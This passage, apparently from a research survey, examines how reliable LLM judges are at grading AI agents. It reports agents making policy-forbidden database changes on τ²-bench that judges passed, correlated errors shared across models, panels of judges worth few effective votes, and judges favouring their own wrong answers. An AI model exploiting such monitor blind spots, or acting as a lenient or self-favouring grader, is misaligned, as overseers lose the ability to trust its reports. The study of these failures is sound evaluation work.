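Im provides the most detailed evidence that judges can pass bad runs even when shown the relevant facts. The study ran two agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, with three repetitions under each of four safeguard settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls and gave a single pass or fail. Im called it twice on every run and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's scoring of the final state.

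The judge agreed with itself on 98.2% of the runs and with the benchmark on 56.2%. When the judge and the benchmark disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of them, and the judge did less than 3 points better. The judge's kappa with the benchmark is about 0.07.

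The benchmark can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs by hand, without seeing any grader's verdicts. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a change it should have refused to make. These are the forbidden changes mentioned earlier, and the judge passed all of them.

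Missing evidence wasn't the main problem for this judge model. The judge didn't have the policy, and Im's software had cut long tool results and removed the middle of long conversations. But when Im added the policy, the judge still passed all 11. It passed 10 with the full conversation, and all 11 with both.

The question is harder to rule out as a cause of the judge's misses. The judge gave one overall verdict, and it might have done better if Im had asked it to list every database change and find the clause that allowed each one. Mohammadi's step judge caught far more wrong-tool faults when told to check each step than when told to judge the reply, although it read the same record both times.

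But better instructions don't always help. Advani tried several changes on 295 τ²-bench runs, including giving judges a checklist of five completion criteria, asking for a turn-by-turn review, and removing the agent's confident closing message. According to Im's account of the results, the judges' AUROC in identifying failed runs was at most 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

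Judges also misapply written criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that passed a table entry because it contained the main conclusion, overlooking other fields that the rubric required. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filter because the answer didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, a statement the rubric didn't require.

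### When the policy makes a judge too strict

Im then gave stronger judges the 120 labelled runs with their full conversations. The table also includes the benchmark's scoring and a simple check that uses no language model. "Correct runs" are the 55 that the annotators approved on all three questions. The last column shows agreement with the annotators on whether the agent handled the request correctly, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs.

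| Grader | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement on the request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Write-expectation check | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

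Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, was clearly better than the other models. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. Testing it only on known violations would have produced a perfect score and hidden those errors.

The policy made the judge, Sol, stricter but worse at telling good runs from bad ones. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. Without the policy, Sol failed 64% of these runs and 20% of the correct ones, a difference of 44 percentage points. With the policy, it failed 96% and 73%, a difference of 23 points.

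*PROBE* (2026) reports a similar problem with a judge of policy compliance. In 207 checks, the judge flagged 159 violations, while human annotators found 42. The judge missed only 4 of those 42, a recall of about 90%, but 121 of its flags were false. For one policy the researchers had classed as critical, every flag was false.

How many of these alarms were mistakes depends partly on what the annotators counted as compliance. Im and the second annotator at first agreed on policy compliance in 65% of runs. They then decided that a run complied if its final state did, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake along the way, and labelled compliance again. In that second round, described earlier, their kappa was still only about 0.31. A judge that applies the policy literally could fail a run for a mistake the annotators had decided to overlook. Some of Sol's 40 rejections may therefore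 be defensible, although Im doesn't report how many were for mistakes of this kind.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had four LLM judges, all given the policy, grade two customer-service agents on τ-bench. The benchmark scored one agent nine percentage points higher, but one judge ranked the other agent first because the judge penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's reward. If the policy forbids the habit, that judge may measure compliance better than the benchmark while still being a bad substitute for it.

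None of Im's graders was useful for judging compliance itself. The four main graders agreed with the final human labels 60% to 67% of the time, while calling every run compliant would have agreed 69% of the time. The annotators disagreed too much for the data to show which grader is best at detecting policy violations. The results on forbidden changes are more reliable, because they hold when Im leaves out every label that the annotators had to settle in a meeting. But they are based on 11 runs, and both annotators worked at the same company.

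### A check that needs one fact per task

The write-expectation check in the table is the simple rule that labelled the airline cancellation a "premature commitment". It also marks a run as failed if the agent didn't make a necessary change. Im uses the benchmark's gold annotations to tell whether a task called for a change, and the tool log to tell whether the agent made one.

The check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but Im's definition of them guaranteed this. A run counted only if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for. The check detects exactly that second condition. The result shows that a trivial rule can reliably catch a serious kind of error that most of the judges missed, but not that the rule is a better grader in general.

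A fairer test is the full set of 53 wrong decisions. The check caught the 11 forbidden changes and 13 runs in which the agent failed to make a necessary change, for a total of 24. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53 but flagged more correct runs as wrong. The difference between the two in judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly was small enough to be chance.

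The shop could easily record whether its agent changed the database, but it is harder to know whether the agent should have. Im suggests specifying the expected outcome for each type of request, which would work for a question about opening hours. A refund request, however, calls for a change only if the order is eligible, so the shop would need to work out eligibility for each order. In a fixed set of test cases, someone has already done that work. On live traffic, a rule has to supply the expected answer, and the check will be wrong whenever the rule is.

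Such a check would still be worth having. Without safeguards, the agents in Im's study made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. The airline tasks include many requests that the agent should refuse, and a judge that passes nearly everything is least useful on those.

### A consistent judge and a correct one

Im's judge looked dependable because it repeated itself so reliably, but repetition says little about whether a verdict is right. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on a run with probability a, and that two calls are independent. The chance that they agree is

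a² + (1 − a)²

A judge with 98.2% self-agreement could equally be almost always right (a = 0.991) or almost always wrong (a = 0.009). Its accuracy could also be anywhere in between if it is reliably right on some runs and reliably wrong on others.

A judge that rarely fails a run can also easily have high self-agreement. If it passed 95% of runs at random, without reading them, two calls on the same run would still agree about 90% of the time.

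Self-agreement shows how much of a judge's error comes from randomness. If a judge's verdict on the same case often changes, calling it several times and taking the majority verdict can help. This would do almost nothing for Im's judge, which gives the same wrong verdict nearly every time.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same combination in judges that choose the better of two answers. It measured test-retest reliability, which is 1 when a judge always repeats its verdicts, for 16 of the 21 models it tested. Qwen 3 8B had the highest, at 0.992. But when shown each pair of answers in both orders, it picked the first answer at a rate 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and was 12.5 points away. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability.

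Testers can expose such a judge by changing what it is shown and checking whether the verdict responds as it should. Swapping two equally good answers should not change the verdict, but removing the eligibility check from a run should turn a pass into a fail. Many reliability tests include only changes that should not affect the verdict, so a judge that passes everything does very well on them.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels is a better check than rerunning the judge, but it can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that graders built to ignore the quality they were meant to assess still matched 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. For example, if good answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a grader can match many of the labels by measuring length. A judge's agreement rate therefore needs to be compared with that of a crude rule, such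 as Im's rule that calls every run compliant, on the same labels.

Teams without human labels sometimes check an LLM judge against a second model instead. This is a better check than calling the same judge again, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

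## Judges that make the same mistakes as the model they grade

Suppose the shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase. A customer asks for the last day they can return a kettle, and the agent counts 30 days from delivery, which gives a date several days too late. The LLM judge has the order record, the policy, and a rubric that requires the date to be right. But if the judge also counts from delivery, it gets the same date as the agent and has no reason to mark the reply wrong.

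The more of an agent's errors the judge shares, the more this inflates the agent's score. Take two agents that each handle 70 of 100 requests correctly, and a judge that passes every correct run. The judge resembles agent A and misses 70% of its errors, so it passes 21 of A's 30 failed runs and gives A a score of 91%. It misses only 40% of agent B's errors, so B scores 82%. The agents are equally accurate, but B would have to handle 85% of its requests correctly to match A's score.

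A judge can also reject correct work. Suppose it works out its own answer to each question and passes the agent only if the two answers match. The judged score then counts every question on which both are right or both give the same wrong answer. The true score counts every question that the agent gets right, whether or not the judge does. Subtracting one from the other gives

judged score − true score = P(same wrong answer) − P(agent right, judge wrong)

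A judge tends to score a much weaker agent too high, because the agent makes many errors that the judge may also make and is seldom right where the judge is wrong. A stronger agent loses credit each time it is right and the judge is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern when grading models against another model's answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

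### How often models share a mistake

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with answers from 349 models and the other from 71. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time. The actual rate was 60%. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

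Models that shared a developer or an architecture agreed more, by about 7 and 8 percentage points respectively on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

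The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand proverbs, models that answered wrongly tended to choose the same wrong option, even in Amharic, where their accuracy was close to guessing. Almost any two models will look alike on a question with one very attractive wrong answer.

### Chance-adjusted similarity

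Accuracy also affects how often two models agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will give the same answer to at least 80% of the questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that accounts for this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

On each question, a model gives every option a probability. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The observed agreement, c, is the average of this chance over all questions.

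Next, work out how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let m be the average of 1/(number of options − 1). Then

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)m

The product a₁a₂ covers agreement on the right answer, and the rest covers agreement on a wrong one. Finally,

CAPA = (c − e) / (1 − e)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, so 0 again means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

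Suppose a judge and an agent each get 70% of four-option questions right and are always certain of their answers. If their answers were unrelated, they would both be right on 49% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.09/3 = 3%, so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they are instead both right on 58% and give the same wrong answer on 18%, they agree on 76%, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

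An older measure, error consistency, measures only whether two models are right and wrong on the same questions. It would treat two models that are always wrong as identical even if they never gave the same answer. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, but it still assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option raises the score. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each question, it uses the answers of all the models outside the pair to estimate how often two models would pick the same wrong answer.

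### Similarity and judge scores

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models that resemble them by asking 39 models the same 8,707 hard questions in multiple-choice and free-response form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges marked each free-response answer right or wrong without a reference answer.

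Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice form, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Much of the 0.84 correlation comes from accuracy. Better models deserve higher scores, and they also tend to resemble a capable judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. That is still substantial, but it doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. For example, a model might do relatively better when it answers in its own words, which multiple-choice accuracy wouldn't reflect. As Goel and colleagues point out, a causal test would have to make a model less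 similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend probably isn't just due to strong models getting only the hardest questions wrong. If the trend continues, judges will become less useful as agents improve, because a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones the judge would make too.

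### Whether newer models still fail together

The models in both studies are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and much smaller models. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). On graduate-level science questions asked without answer options, every model failed on the same 12.7%. Agent tasks seldom offer answer options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together on agent tasks.

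These results show that current models share failures, but not that the best models share more of them than weaker ones do. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests common sense with trick questions, offers some evidence that they don't. Among the 12 models tested, the five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. But the paper measured similarity as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed. If one model fails 5% of the questions and another fails 50%, this ratio can't exceed 10%, even if the weaker model fails every question the stronger one does. A strong model could therefore look distinctive just because it seldom fails. Whether the best models' mistakes are still becoming more alike is an open question.

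### Choosing a judge from another company

Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's helps less than one might expect. In a smaller test of 15 models on a mix of subjects, Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

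Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula for two models that check the same claims. Applied to two judges reading the same bad runs, let p₁ and p₂ be the share of those runs that each judge wrongly passes, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both wrongly pass is

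p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two judges misses 20% of the bad runs and ρ is 0.36, both miss 9.8% of them. Replacing one judge with an equally good but less similar model, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with a judge that misses 15%, while ρ stays at 0.36, lowers it to 8.1%. A somewhat better judge from the same company can therefore be as useful as a more independent one from another company.

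The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

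### Giving the judge the right answer

A reference answer should let a judge catch errors that it would have made itself, but only if the judge grades by the reference rather than by its own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this when the two conflict.

They took questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, keeping only replacements that differed from the judge's own answer. They then wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge graded both candidates against whichever reference it received. Given the replacement, a judge that rejected every answer would be right half the time, and one that ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge would always be wrong. The table shows accuracy on science questions when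 the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o did about as well as a judge that rejects everything, and the largest losses were on candidates that matched the replaced reference. Llama-3.3-70B did worse, and must have passed at least 28% of the answers that contradicted the reference it was given.

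These failures are severe, but the task is odd. A random replacement can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, and it is somewhat reasonable for a judge to refuse to mark it correct. Judges lost much less accuracy on most datasets when the replacement was plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so the problem may be small for the newest reasoning models. Changing the prompt was a poor remedy for older and cheaper judges. A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

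Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' own beliefs. When a judge had answered a question wrongly, they replaced the reference answer with that wrong answer, and the judge graded about as accurately as it did with the original reference. This only partly fits their explanation, because the original reference contradicted the judge on those questions and the judge still graded well against it. Perhaps the judge held those beliefs weakly. Replacing the reference with a famous person's name harmed grading more than using an obscure one, and replacements harmed it more for stable facts than for fast-changing ones, so the strength of the belief seems to matter more than disagreement alone.

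Such conflicts can easily arise over a company's own rules. A model that has learned from thousands of other shops that return periods start at delivery may be less likely to accept a gold annotation that counts from purchase.

A judge can also reject correct material because the reference leaves it out, as seems to have happened with the news summaries Kumar and colleagues tested. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same error.

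### Grading questions that the judge can't answer

Two papers from 2024 tested LLM judges without reference answers on questions at the limit of their ability. *LiveBench* had GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to competition mathematics and logic puzzles, and it made so many errors that the benchmark's designers rejected LLM judges for such tasks. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, judges did reasonably well on easier exam questions, but none exceeded 70% accuracy on graduate-level science, where guessing would get 50%.

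Models have improved a lot since then, so a test today would need much harder questions. But the problem remains, because teams also use judges to grade the hardest work their agents can do.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A judge that couldn't have written a program can still run its tests. In the kettle example, the judge would do better if the shop asked it to copy the purchase date from the record and add 30 days than if it asked whether the agent's date looked right. But this only works if the check doesn't depend on the same misunderstanding. A judge that also takes the purchase date to mean the delivery date will copy the wrong date, add 30 days correctly, and still pass the reply.

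### Nine judges and two votes

If one judge has blind spots, a team can ask several and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. Suppose there are k judges whose errors all have the same variance v, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(kv + k(k − 1)ρv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With n fully independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

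n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and as one vote if it is 1. As the number of judges, k, grows, the effective number of votes, n, approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges count as fewer than 2.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes.

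The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of those pairs they split between the two wrong labels, and on the other 29 they all gave the same wrong label. Those 29 made up 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts, and a team that checked only the pairs where its judges disagreed would have missed them.

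None of the usual remedies helped much. Changing the wording or making the answers more random left the effective number of votes at about 2.2, and asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.9. Keeping only the best judge from each developer also gave 1.9, and the three most correlated pairs each consisted of judges from different companies. Weighting the judges by their accuracy gained 0.2 percentage points. On a separate test in which judges picked the better of two answers, the panel had an effective number of votes of 2.0 and did worse than its best member.

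People's votes overlap too, but less than those of LLM judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people because the correct label was by definition the one that most people chose.

The judges on a panel can also share a view that people don't hold, and their agreement won't reveal this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings by people and by three LLM judges. On one of five traits, responsiveness to the user, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras calls the result suggestive, and with 25 models and five traits it could be partly due to chance.

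### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes is calculated from correlations between pairs of judges, and Chen proves that these correlations can't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the first two err independently. If the third errs only when exactly one of the other two does, all three are never wrong together. If the third errs only when the other two are both wrong or both right, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases, so the effective number of votes is three in both.

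Real panels seem to fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. Chen's statistical model used the pairwise correlations among the 67 models to predict that all of them would fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems. The actual figure was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high (90% interval: 1.7 to 3.4 times). The size of the excess is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, and a few wrong answer keys would account for much of it.

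Tieman and Markou looked for a way to pick models that make different mistakes. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, on the theory that text from similar processes contains similar patterns. Pairs whose responses shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the link was modest (−0.22 on average after controlling for meaning and ability). When five-model panels chosen this way decided by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. The improvement is small but useful, especially since the method needs no labels.

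### A different kind of judge, with the same errors

The judges discussed so far all write text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a judge with a different design would make different mistakes. They compared TypeSafe's Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict, with three inexpensive LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

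Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven datasets with graded scales, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, for example because every judge tends to grade harshly, so the researchers measured how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. At those rates, independent errors would have matched Jev's 50.3% of the time.

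More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. With more reasoning effort, the figure was 97.2%. The LLM judges also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. On one dataset of learners' essays, they repeated the Decider's exact grades no more often than chance predicts. But all 36 of their verdicts were wrong in the same direction as the Decider's, and 20 were even further from the human rating.

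The overlap limits what a team can gain by combining the two kinds of judge. Usually, the cheap classifier decides the cases it is confident about, and an LLM judge handles the rest. This approach cut costs by more than half on most datasets. But the best combination of Jev with the inexpensive LLM judges was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. Jev's confident errors never reached an LLM judge, which would seldom have corrected them anyway.

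### When the label is wrong

Every figure for shared errors depends on someone's decision about what counts as an error. If the answer key is wrong on a question, models that answer it correctly will all appear to make the same mistake.

A few wrong labels can make independent judges look correlated. Suppose nine judges each err independently on a random 10% of questions, and 5% of the labels are wrong in a way that makes every judge look mistaken. Each judge then appears to be wrong on 14.5% of the questions, and any two appear to be wrong together on 5.95%. The correlation between their apparent errors is (0.0595 − 0.145²)/(0.145 × 0.855), or 0.31. By the formula for effective votes, the nine independent judges would seem to be worth only 2.6.

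One way to look for bad labels is to start with the questions that every model gets wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did this with medical questions that all 12 models in their main comparison had missed. They selected those where at least eight models had chosen the same answer and inspected them for recurring patterns. Such agreement could come from a wrong answer key or from an error the models share. The models' answers alone can't show which, so someone with medical knowledge has to check the key.

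Disputed labels also weaken the 96% figure. Six of the seven datasets that Rao and Callison-Burch used had several human raters per text, and those six contributed 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors. The raters disagreed on 62 of the 72. The other ten errors contradicted a unanimous human verdict, but ten is too few to support a precise rate. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges were not given.

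Wrong labels can't explain all of the correlation, though. All nine judges in Kohli's panel missed the same 51 pairs, so at most 51 wrong labels could have made every judge look wrong. Even if all 51 labels were wrong, they would produce a correlation of only about 0.11, not 0.39. Debatable labels, which are common in the dataset, could add to this. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

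Better evidence comes from a test that needs no labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and this check alone could show that at least 11% were false. The check gives a minimum because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The shop could run the same test by asking its judges, in separate calls, whether the agent checked eligibility before the refund and whether it paid without checking.

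Bad labels can also hide shared errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people or models who made the reference labels share the judges' biases, a comparison with those labels will understate the judges' common error without any sign of a problem. It proposes a way to estimate this overlap, but every real panel in its tests violated the estimate's assumptions. If the shop had a language model draft its gold annotations, the agent, the judge and the approved answer could all rely on the same wrong return date, and the test case would pass.

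## Whether judges favour their own answers

If the shop's agent and judge are the same model, the judge may share the agent's mistakes. It may also favour a reply because it wrote it, which researchers call self-preference. Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge can pick its own answer for other reasons. The answer may be better, or the judge may be guessing. A model that couldn't solve a question often can't recognise the right solution either, and may pick its own wrong answer about as readily as any other answer.

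The right remedy depends on why a judge picks its own answer. If that answer is better, nothing needs correcting. If the judge is guessing, it needs more evidence or a more capable replacement. Using a judge from another vendor is the natural remedy only if the original judge favours its own writing.

The best-known early evidence comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found that models could recognise their own news summaries and tended to prefer them. Models that were better at recognising their summaries also preferred them more strongly, which suggested that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. But a model may also prefer its own summaries because they are better. Later researchers therefore used questions with checkable answers and counted only a judge's votes for its own wrong answers. This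 excludes votes for answers that deserved to win, but a judge that can't tell which answer is correct may still choose its own wrong one by guessing.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for guessing. They start with the probability that a judge votes for its own answer over a competitor's, averaged over both orders of presentation. Illegitimate self-preference, I, is the average of this probability over the questions where the judge's answer is worse. Let L be the average where its answer is better, and A the share of questions where it is better. The judge's votes for itself then exceed what it deserves by

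(1 − A)I − A(1 − L)

Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 60% of questions, and the judge votes for it on 90% of those. On the other 40% of questions, it flips a coin. The share of votes for its own answer exceeds the share of questions on which that answer is better by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. The judge therefore seems to overrate itself by 14 percentage points, even though a coin flip favours neither answer.

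For each question where the judge's answer lost, Roytburg and colleagues found answers by other models that had lost to the same competitor. They then had the judge compare these answers with the competitor's. If the judge is only guessing, it should vote for the substitutes as often as for its own answer.

In the kettle example, the customer bought the kettle on 3 June and received it on 8 June, so the last day for a return is 3 July. The judge answered 8 July, and the competitor correctly answered 3 July. In this illustration with invented probabilities, the judge votes for its own answer with probability 0.66 when that answer comes first and 0.58 when it comes second, an average of 0.62. When another model's reply, also 8 July, replaces the judge's own, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.50, an average of 0.55. The older measure would count the full 0.62 as self-preference, but only the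 difference between the two averages, 0.07, depends on who wrote the reply.

A paired t-test then checks whether such differences average more than zero. With n questions, a mean difference d and a standard deviation σ,

t = d / (σ/√n)

If 100 questions gave a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.30, t would be 2.33. A judge with no preference for its own answers would produce a value that high about 1% of the time.

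Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets that ranged from mathematics and code to translation and news summaries. The table shows five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Judge | Wrong answers tested | Votes for its own | Votes for another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
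| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

Most of the apparent self-preference remains even when none of the answers being compared is the judge's own. But the difference between including and excluding the judge's answer grows with the size of the model, which is worrying because teams usually want a capable judge.

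The paper's best-known number, 89.6%, has different meanings in the abstract and the introduction. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay statistically significant, while in the introduction it is the average share that the judge's uncertainty accounts for. The results fit the introduction, because the control lowers measured self-preference by an average of 89.6% over the 50 combinations of judge and dataset that exclude news summaries. Including the four news combinations raises the average to 93.5%. Of all 54 combinations, 28 stay significant.

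Even on that reading, the average reduction of 89.6% understates the remaining bias. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own, and these offset the combinations where bias remained. Capping each reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. The older measure also gives a judge that votes at random a self-preference of 50%, so a large reduction mainly shows how inflated that measure was. In the 28 significant combinations, judges were on average about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for their own inferior answer than for another model's, which could easily decide a close ranking.

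The rerun of the news-summary experiment reversed the early finding. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. This doesn't prove that they are biased against their own summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4's summaries and their substitutes may have differed in quality even when both were judged worse than the same competitor.

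Wrong answers to factual questions pose a similar difficulty. A judge that wrongly counts the return period from delivery will favour any reply that gives 8 July, whoever wrote it, and the control does not account for this if the substitute gives a different wrong date. Roytburg and colleagues repeated part of the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The estimated preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, so it is still unclear how much of the remaining preference is agreement with the answer.

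### Newer judges

Roytburg and colleagues tested judges ranging from GPT-3.5 to Llama 4 Scout, all of which are now old. Several 2026 studies still find self-preference in newer models, though none separates it from guessing as directly.

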